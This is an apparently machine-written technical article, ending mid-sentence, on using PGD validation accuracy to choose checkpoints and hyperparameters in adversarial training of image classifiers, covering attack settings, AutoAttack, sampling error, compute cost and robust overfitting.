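# PGD validation accuracy as a criterion for early stopping and hyperparameter selection in adversarial training

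## Background: adversarial training, the PGD attack and validation scores

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, resist small, deliberate changes to its input. An attacker who knows an ordinary network's weights can make it mislabel an image it had labeled correctly by shifting every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the trainer runs this kind of attack on the training images throughout training and updates the weights on the attacked versions. The outcome depends on when training ends and on settings such as the learning rate, so the trainer has many candidate networks to choose from. Trainers usually choose by accuracy on held-out images under an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD).

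A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. This is called an ℓ∞ limit because it caps the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall length of the perturbation. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows.

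### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as the same search with an attacker placed inside it. For a finite training set, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, add up the worst-case loss of each image, here called $L_i$, and look for the weights that make the total smallest:

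$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \text{where} \quad L_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta$ has one number for each pixel value, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The loss $\ell$ is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by looking for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

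For a deep network, the inner problem has many local maxima, and nobody can solve it exactly at useful scale. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though isolated higher ones might exist. The case for using PGD in both training and evaluation depends heavily on this conjecture.

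After perturbing each image in a batch, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images and takes an ordinary descent step. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the inner maximization is solved exactly and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

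### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest way to approximate the inner maximum is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in that direction. This single step would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the input across the allowed range, but it isn't, and a network can learn to withstand FGSM while remaining defenceless against attacks with more steps. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes an abrupt form of this failure called catastrophic overfitting.

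PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. It usually begins at a random perturbation inside the limit. One update has two parts:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}), y)\right)$$

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \max(\min(\tilde{\delta}, \epsilon), -\epsilon)$$

The index $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first line moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss. The second line is the projection, which sets any component outside the interval from −ε to ε to the nearest endpoint. PGD-k means PGD with k such steps.

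Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100/255, the perturbation limit is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. Earlier PGD steps have raised the perturbation to 7/255, so the network now receives 107/255. If the gradient there is positive, the next step raises the perturbation to 9/255, the projection cuts it to 8/255, and the pixel value becomes 108/255. If the gradient is negative, the step lowers the perturbation to 5/255, which is within the limit, and the pixel value becomes 105/255. FGSM cannot reverse direction in this way because it computes the gradient only once, before moving. An attack on images must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so a value of 252/255 can rise by at most 3/255, even with a limit of 8/255.

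Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of this size. Rice and colleagues used ten.

### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different objective under the name TRADES. They divide robust error into natural error, the share of images that the network gets wrong with no attack at all, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to carry them across. TRADES has a term for each:

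$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \left[ \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i + \delta)) \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the perturbed one, and the correct label plays no part in it. A large β therefore buys stability under attack and pays for it in clean accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ.)

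The exchange is steep on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, and a limit of 0.031, which is just under 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The objective does not determine the right β, so the trainer has to pick it using a score. Of the two obvious scores, one leads to a larger β and the other to a smaller one.

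### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The right-hand column of that table is not robust accuracy. Let $R(f)$ be the robust accuracy of a network $f$ on some set of images, and $A(f)$ its accuracy when a particular attack supplies the perturbations. An image counts towards $R(f)$ only if the network labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation. The attack tries a handful of them. An image that survives all perturbations also survives that handful, so every image in the first count is in the second, and

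$$R(f) \le A(f)$$

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every image where success is possible. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The weights were the same each time, so the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% reflects a better search for adversarial examples.

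An overestimate of robust accuracy does not affect the choice between networks if it is the same for every candidate. If PGD overstated every candidate's robust accuracy by exactly five points, the candidate with the best PGD accuracy would still be the most robust. Write $g(f) = A(f) - R(f)$ for the gap between PGD accuracy and robust accuracy, and suppose that $f_2$ is more robust than $f_1$. Then $f_1$ will still have the higher PGD accuracy whenever $g(f_1) - g(f_2)$ is larger than $R(f_2) - R(f_1)$. For example, if the two networks are half a point apart in robust accuracy, this happens when PGD overstates $f_1$ by one point more than $f_2$. The size of the gap therefore matters less than how much it varies across the candidates, and no general argument determines that variation.

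*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The loss causes problems when a network's output scores (its logits) are large. Multiplying all the logits by a large positive constant changes none of the network's decisions, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But the probability of the predicted label moves towards 1, and for a correctly labelled image the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the same PGD attack became far more successful after they divided the logits by a constant. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more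 robust than it is.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model:

- APGD-CE runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice ε and halves when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when the best loss has stalled, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect on it.
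- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses random search with up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 deterministic models from published defences. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13.

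In their tests, the gap between accuracy under APGD-CE alone and under the full AutoAttack set also varied widely between models. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had 44.75% accuracy under APGD-CE and 44.04% under AutoAttack, while a defence that Zhang and Xu published in 2020 had 71.40% and 36.45%. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one that ranked first under APGD-CE, with 89.48% accuracy, had 0% under AutoAttack. These models came from unrelated defences, though, and some had masked gradients. Checkpoints from one adversarial training run have much more in common, so it is quite possible that their gaps are nearly equal.

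AutoAttack remains in wide use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness and describes it as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues tested a classifier with random internal states against the version of AutoAttack for randomized models and measured 76.63% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.59% when they tested the classifier on perturbations made on a different network. They therefore do not treat the AutoAttack figure as a worst case.

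Trainers usually run AutoAttack only at the end, to check the network they have already selected with PGD, because running it on a hundred or more checkpoints would take far more computation. For an image that no attack succeeds on, the standard version of AutoAttack makes nineteen gradient-based runs of 100 steps each, followed by the 5,000 queries of Square Attack, while PGD-10 takes ten steps.

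### Data splits and the two senses of early stopping

A trainer fits the weights on the training set, chooses between candidate networks on the validation set, and uses the test set only to report how the chosen network performs. PGD validation accuracy is a candidate's accuracy on validation images under PGD. If the trainer instead picks the checkpoint with the best test score, that score will tend to overstate the network's performance, because the checkpoint may have won partly by luck on those particular images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no validation set, so the trainer has to set aside some of the training images, and Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000.

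In this literature, "early stopping" can mean ending training early or ending the attack early. The second means cutting short the PGD steps while making the training examples, for instance soon after the network first mislabels the image. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) separates the two meanings in a survey of the settings used by 21 published methods. Two methods ended training early, two others ended the attack early, and the remaining 17 did neither.

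Ending the attack early changes what the network learns, and it can also change the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. When Pang and colleagues applied one such rule to a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, PGD-10 accuracy barely changed (53.58% to 53.22%), and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04%. A change of settings alone, within one training recipe, thus widened the gap from about 5.1 points to 7.2. This comparison is closer to the trainer's situation than one between unrelated defences.

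From here on, early stopping means keeping an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), even if training continues past it. The trainer can finish the run, score the saved checkpoints on validation data and keep the best one. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) treats this as a default part of adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in a run while the training loss still improves.

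### The two decisions and selection regret

The trainer must choose which checkpoint of a run to keep and which settings (learning rate, weight decay, β and so on) to train with. For each choice, the trainer scores a list of candidates using a criterion and takes the one with the best score. Selection regret is the robust test accuracy of the best available candidate minus that of the selected candidate. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of this kind, so it must be estimated by accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack.

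The following numbers are invented. A run has three saved checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | PGD validation accuracy | AutoAttack test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 100 | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| Epoch 105 | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Epoch 200 | 47.0% | 43.2% |

PGD validation accuracy selects epoch 105. The most robust checkpoint is epoch 100, so the regret is 48.5 − 47.9 = 0.6 points. Keeping the last checkpoint would give a regret of 5.3 points. In this example, PGD ranks the top two checkpoints in the wrong order but still avoids nearly all of the regret of keeping the last one, so counting ranking errors would be a poor way to measure a criterion.

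Regret measures a checkpoint only against the others on the list. If all three checkpoints were fragile, a criterion could reach zero regret by choosing the least fragile. When AutoAttack accuracy is used in place of true robust accuracy, errors in AutoAttack also affect the computed regret. A checkpoint can look like the best choice because none of the four attacks finds its weakness.

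## Measuring PGD accuracy on validation data: attack settings, sample size and cost

The trainer fills in the PGD column of that table for a real run by attacking the same held-out images at every checkpoint. Two scores are comparable only if nothing but the weights changed between them, so most of the steps below keep everything else fixed.

1. Before training starts, set aside some of the training images and never train on them.
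2. Fix the threat model, normally the same one as in the final test.
3. Choose the attack's number of steps, step size, number of restarts and loss.
4. Fix the attack's random seed and present the images in the same order, without random crops or flips, so that each image gets the same starting perturbation every time.
5. Put the network in evaluation mode, which stops some of its layers from behaving as they do during training.
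6. After every epoch (one pass over the training images), run the attack, record the accuracy, and save the weights if this is the best score so far.
7. At the end of the run, take the checkpoint with the best score and test it once on the test set with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

### Attack settings

More recent work often stays close to the settings of Rice and colleagues, who used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and ten PGD steps of size 2/255. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods, most of them low-compute variants of adversarial training. It holds out 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) uses a longer attack, PGD-40,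 on 1,024 images. Other papers hold out more data. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also holds out a tenth of the training set.

The measured difference between two networks can depend heavily on the attack's perturbation limit. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one against perturbations of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the other against perturbations of up to 0.2. Under PGD-20 with a limit of 0.1, their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. With a limit of 0.2, they were 8.35% and 68.24%. Someone who cared about the larger limit but validated at the smaller one would see the second network lead by about 2 percentage points instead of about 60.

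The number of steps and the step size determine how far the attack can move. With a limit of 8/255 and a random start, a pixel's perturbation may have to cross from −8/255 to 8/255, which takes eight steps of 2/255. PGD-10 has enough steps for this, but PGD-3 does not. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found PGD-3 misleading in runs that suddenly lost their robustness.

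Extra attack steps lower some networks' accuracy more than others'. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, going from PGD-10 to PGD-50 lowered the accuracy of networks trained with single-step FGSM by 0.5 points (42.99% to 42.49%) and that of networks trained with PGD by 2.0 points (48.35% to 46.31%). Plotting the attack's mean loss at each step is a simple way to check whether it has enough steps. In Durgule's experiments the curve flattened before step 20, so more steps of the same attack would have made little difference. Even when the curve is flat, a different attack could do better.

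A restart runs the attack again from a new random perturbation. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every run, so adding restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

The main alternative to cross-entropy as the attack's loss is the margin loss, which is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class:

$$\max_{i \neq y} f_\theta(x+\delta)_i - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

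The margin loss is positive exactly when the network mislabels the image, so an attack that maximizes it directly targets an error. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it makes attacks converge faster. When they also used it to generate training examples, the resulting networks showed signs of gradient masking. The networks' accuracy was up to 6.35 points lower under a stronger set of attacks than under PGD-40 with the margin loss. They therefore recommend using strong attacks on the validation set too, not only in the final test.

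A fixed seed removes one source of noise when comparing checkpoints. Pan used one to track 1,000 validation images as a model lost robustness, so that every checkpoint faced identical PGD-10 starting points. It is also sensible to give the validation attack its own random number generator, because sharing one with training means that measuring a run can alter it. Pan found that adding measurements during training disturbed the stream of random numbers and changed which runs collapsed.

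### Batch normalization and averaged weights

Evaluation mode matters mainly because of batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales each internal activation $z$ using a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch and also keeps running averages of them. In evaluation mode it uses the running averages. If the trainer forgets to switch modes, the score of each image depends on which other images share its batch, and the validation images leak into the stored averages.

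There is a less obvious problem when the trainer also scores averaged weights. Adversarial training often keeps a running average $\bar{w}$ of the weights $w$, which Pan and Yao's benchmark updates with a decay rate of 0.9995:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

With one update per batch, this average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs at a batch size of 128. The training loop passes images through the network with weights $w$, not the one with weights $\bar{w}$, so the averaged network's means and variances may not fit its own activations.

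Pan reports that averaged weights with such stale statistics score at chance level, 10% on CIFAR-10. Recomputing the statistics from 4,096 training images before each evaluation fixed this. Without this step, the paper's central observation, that the averaged weights stay robust while the ordinary weights lose their robustness, disappeared. In checkpoint selection, the same mistake would make the trainer reject the averaged weights at every epoch, however good they were. Measuring clean accuracy alongside PGD accuracy helps to catch the mistake. If the ordinary weights label 80% of clean images correctly and their average labels 10% correctly, the measurement is almost certainly at fault.

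The averaged weights are often the better candidates. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments without extra data, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so stopping a little too early or too late reduced robust accuracy less.

### Sampling error

A validation score is an estimate from a limited number of images. If a network withstands the attack on a share $p$ of all images, its score on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of

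$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 47% to 53%. Nearby checkpoints often differ by less than this margin, but the score can still help choose between them because the trainer scores all checkpoints on the same images, and an unusually hard set of images lowers every score together.

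Only the images on which two checkpoints disagree affect the difference between their scores. Let $b$ be the share that only the first checkpoint gets right, and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference is $b - c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(b + c) - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If two checkpoints are about equally accurate and disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1.0 percentage point, when both are tested on the same 1,000 images. It would be 2.2 points if each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images.

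| Validation images | Standard error of one score at 50% | Standard error of a difference, with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

With 1,000 images and 100 disagreements, a split of 55 to 45 gives a lead of one point, which could easily be chance. A split of 60 to 40 gives a lead of two points, or two standard errors.

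The 10% is an assumption, but Pan's data make it plausible. On 500 validation images, 16 networks from healthy runs largely agreed on which images survived AutoAttack, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82. If Pan computed this on yes-or-no outcomes with the usual correction for ties, two networks with 50% accuracy would disagree on about 9% of images. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single run probably disagree on fewer, which would make the standard error of their accuracy difference smaller still.

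Training the same network several times with different seeds does not enlarge the validation set. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of how to choose which images to label, points out that pooling repeated predictions on the same images across seeds does not make them independent observations. Three networks scored on the same 1,000 images give 3,000 predictions, but the sample is still 1,000 images.

Small differences between runs are also hard to detect. Gowal and colleagues train two networks for each setting and keep the one with the better validation score. When they trained their baseline ten times, robust test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the validation difference had a standard error of one point, they would pick the better of two such networks only about six times in ten. Picking the worse one would matter little, since the two usually differ by about a quarter of a point.

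Holding out more images reduces the error but leaves fewer for training. Halving the standard error requires four times as many validation images. No number of images removes the gap between PGD accuracy and robust accuracy, because that gap comes from the attack.

### Why the winning score is too high

The best of many noisy scores tends to be one that luck has helped. Suppose that all the checkpoints on the list have the same accuracy $A$ under the validation attack. The score of checkpoint $j$ is then

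$$S_j = A + s + e_j$$

where $s$ is the error that all the checkpoints share because they face the same images, and $e_j$ is the checkpoint's own error. The shared error cannot affect which checkpoint wins. If any two checkpoints differ with a standard error of 1.0 point, as in the example above, each $e_j$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7 points.

If the errors in the checkpoints' validation scores are independent and normally distributed, the largest of ten errors averages 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of a hundred averages 2.5. With a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints therefore scores about 1.1 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of a hundred about 1.8 points too high. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar errors, so the inflation in a real run is likely to be smaller. It is still too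 large for the highest validation score to be reported as the network's accuracy.

When the candidates are equally robust, this inflation causes no loss of robustness, because any checkpoint selected is as good as the others and the selection regret is zero.

Noise does harm when the candidates differ and a worse one gets lucky. Take two checkpoints whose robust accuracies differ by $d$ points, and suppose that PGD overstates both by the same amount. If the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\tau$, the trainer picks the worse one with probability $\Phi(-d/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average regret is

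$$d \cdot \Phi(-d/\tau)$$

With $\tau$ at one point, a half-point difference leads to the wrong choice 31% of the time and an average regret of 0.15 points. A three-point difference leads to the wrong choice about one time in 700. The average regret never exceeds 0.17 points for a difference of any size, because the differences that are hard to detect are small, so a wrong choice loses little accuracy.

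Selection becomes less reliable when there are many candidate checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint is a point better than 99 others, which are equally good, and the errors are independent as before. The highest-scoring of the 99 gains about 1.8 points from noise and outscores the best checkpoint roughly five times in six, so the average regret is more than 0.8 points. Selecting with 1,000 images therefore finds a plateau of good epochs easily but often misses a single outstanding epoch. That is another reason to include averaged weights, which change slowly, among the candidates.

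### Cost

The attack takes most of the compute, measured here in passes, where one pass is a forward and backward pass for one image. PGD-10 training needs ten passes per image to build the perturbation and one to update the weights, so an epoch with 49,000 training images takes 49,000 × 11 = 539,000 passes. Single-step training needs one pass for the attack and one for the update, or 98,000 per epoch. Validation needs only the attack and a forward pass to get the final label, which takes little compute and is not included in the table.

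| Attack on 1,000 validation images | Passes | Added to an epoch of PGD-10 training | Added to an epoch of single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10,000 | 2% | 10% |
| PGD-40 | 40,000 | 7% | 41% |
| PGD-50 with 10 restarts | 500,000 | 93% | 510% |

Scoring every epoch with PGD-10 adds little computation to ordinary adversarial training and a manageable amount to single-step training. With 45,000 images left for training, running PGD-10 on 5,000 validation images adds about 10% to the computation of a PGD-10 training epoch. The same number of passes would be enough to run PGD-50 on 1,000 images. Using more images reduces the sampling error, while using more attack steps reduces the overestimate of robust accuracy.

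Dropping each image as soon as the attack succeeds on it saves passes, since further restarts cannot make it count as correct again. If half of the images are misclassified in the first run of PGD-50, the other nine restarts need to attack only about 500 images each. The total then falls from 500,000 passes to at most 275,000, or 51% of an epoch of PGD-10 training. Scoring every epoch with PGD-10 and running the long attack only on the few best checkpoints at the end takes even fewer passes, and it works as long as the most robust checkpoint ranks near the top under PGD-10.

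The number of passes predicts running time only roughly. Pan and Yao measured 1,996 seconds for 100 epochs of single-step FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 6,954 seconds for PGD training, a ratio of 3.5. Counting passes gives a ratio of 5.5 for a ten-step attack. Anyone with a tight budget is better off timing the validation step on their own machine.

### Accuracy or robust loss

The same attack yields a robust loss, the average cross-entropy on the perturbed validation images. This loss has some appeal as a criterion because it can change even when no predicted label does. Accuracy on 1,000 images changes only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so checkpoints or hyperparameter settings can tie. An imperfect attack makes the measured loss too low and the measured accuracy too high.

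A few images can dominate the loss, however. Suppose a network already mislabels five of 1,000 images under attack and becomes far more confident in those mistakes, so the loss on each rises from 2 to 42. The average loss rises by 0.2, but accuracy does not change. If all the other losses fall slightly and a few more images survive the attack, accuracy will improve while the average loss worsens. The loss also depends on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the predicted labels.

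Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared selecting checkpoints by the target metric, such as accuracy, with selecting them by a validation loss, in ordinary training without attacks. They used 26 tabular datasets and two image sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and measured how far each selected checkpoint fell short of the best test result in the run. When training ran to the end and they chose among all the checkpoints, selecting by the target metric often did as well as selecting by a validation loss, or better. The order often changed under patience-based stopping, which ends training once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and selecting by the target metric could then fall further short than selecting by a loss.

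That result supports using PGD accuracy to choose among the checkpoints of a finished run, since the trainer ultimately wants accuracy under attack. Robust loss can break ties. The support is indirect because Apicella and colleagues did not study adversarial training.

Durgule also asked whether the course of a PGD attack can reveal how robust a network is. Durgule compared the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks with a third trained only on clean images, which had 0% accuracy under attack at both limits. For each network, Durgule ran PGD-20 once on each of 3,000 test images that the network labelled correctly without an attack. At every step, Durgule recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and whether the predicted label had changed.

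The clean-trained network's loss rose sharply, while the two robust networks' losses rose slowly and ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the sixty-point difference in accuracy and concludes that the average loss does not reliably indicate robustness. But the losses come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, and the sixty-point difference appears only at 0.2. At 0.1 the two networks' accuracies differ by 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against using robust loss as a criterion.

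At the first step, the average cosine similarity of the gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more accurate under attack at both limits, so, at least between these two, more closely aligned gradients did not indicate a more robust network.

The number of steps before the first wrong label separated the three networks most clearly. The clean-trained network mislabeled most images at the first step, the network trained at 0.1 first mislabeled images at scattered steps, and the network trained at 0.2 still labeled many images correctly after all 20. Unlike the other two measures, this one also gives the PGD accuracy, which is the fraction of images that the network never mislabels during the attack.

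## Choosing a checkpoint by PGD validation accuracy

Robust overfitting, the late decline in robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues named and measured, is the main reason to score checkpoints in adversarial training. In ordinary training without attacks, by contrast, test loss tends to keep falling throughout the run, so the best checkpoint usually comes from near the end.

The reported robust test error is 100% minus the accuracy on test images under PGD, so an error of 43.2% means a PGD accuracy of 56.8%.

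### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet, a much larger network than a ResNet-18. They trained it for 200 epochs against PGD-10 with a limit of 8/255, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped sharply after the first cut and soon reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then climbed and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. Keeping the last checkpoint instead of the best one would have lost 8.2 points of PGD accuracy and required nearly a hundred extra epochs. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, so it would not have revealed the decline in robustness.

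The same pattern appeared in the other image sets, which were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small images in a hundred classes), and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs).

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Lowest robust test error | Mean of last five epochs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
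| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The last column is the selection regret, measured with PGD, of always keeping a late checkpoint. The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting from scratch, and its error over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost nine points. The extra training first lowered the network's error from 66.4% to 62.7%, then raised it sharply. With ℓ2 limits of 128/255, the differences were smaller, at 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

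When Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet, wider networks reached lower error at their best checkpoints, but a large gap in error between the best and final checkpoints remained at every width.

The trainer also cannot detect robust overfitting from the training images alone. Running PGD on a training batch exposes catastrophic overfitting, but during robust overfitting, PGD accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on held-out images.

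Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern in text. They adversarially trained the language model BERT-base to classify sentences as positive or negative, using three training methods with ten attack steps each. The robust training loss reached zero within a few epochs, but the robust test loss under PGD-10 rose throughout training, which counts against the common practice of keeping the last checkpoint.

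The evidence from text is weaker than that from images, partly because the loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy. PGD also perturbs word embeddings, whereas a real attacker would have to change the words themselves. Zhu and Rao tested flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level. It kept the robust test loss under PGD low for all three methods, but this did not always improve resistance to word substitutions. Under a word-substitution attack, flooding raised accuracy from 8.94% to 11.93% for one method and lowered it from 14.56% to 11.24% for another.

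### Learning-rate schedules

The best CIFAR-10 checkpoint appeared just after a sudden cut in the learning rate, but gentler schedules did not prevent the robust overfitting that followed. Rice and colleagues tried four on a ResNet-18 variant. One lowered the rate in many small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, one followed a cosine curve down to zero, and one raised the rate linearly and then lowered it again. The error curves became smoother, but the best checkpoint from each gentler schedule was worse than the best from the sudden cut.

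The size of the learning rate cut also affected the lowest error. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 gave a lowest error of 46.7%. Cutting it to 0.006 gave 46.0%, and cutting it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%.

With the learning-rate schedule that rises and then falls, the best checkpoint came near the end of the run. This suggests that trainers could avoid checkpoint selection by timing the schedule so that training ends at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues did this with single-step FGSM training. A 50-epoch run ended at 53.2% error, while a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate cuts reached 53.7% at its best and ended at 59.8%. But they had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because shorter runs stopped too soon and longer ones overfitted. Trainers still need held-out images to find the right length.

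The trainer can't copy the best epoch from someone else's run either. Gowal and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at the same two points, but their network's validation score peaked shortly after the second cut, about 75 minutes into a run of about 90 minutes.

These curves also show that patience-based stopping can end training just before the largest gain if PGD validation accuracy levels off before a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Training past the scheduled cuts and then choosing among the saved checkpoints is safer.

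### The test with 1,000 held-out images

Rice and colleagues tested PGD validation accuracy as a selection criterion. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 variant on the rest, and tracked its robust error on both the held-out images and the test set. The two errors stayed close throughout training. The checkpoint with the best validation score had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint in the run was 46.7%. The selection regret was 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

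Even this small figure probably overstates the loss. Let $T_j$ be the PGD accuracy of checkpoint $j$ on the test images, and let $A_j$ be the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of such images. If the validation images select checkpoint $v$, the measured regret is

$$\max_j T_j - T_v$$

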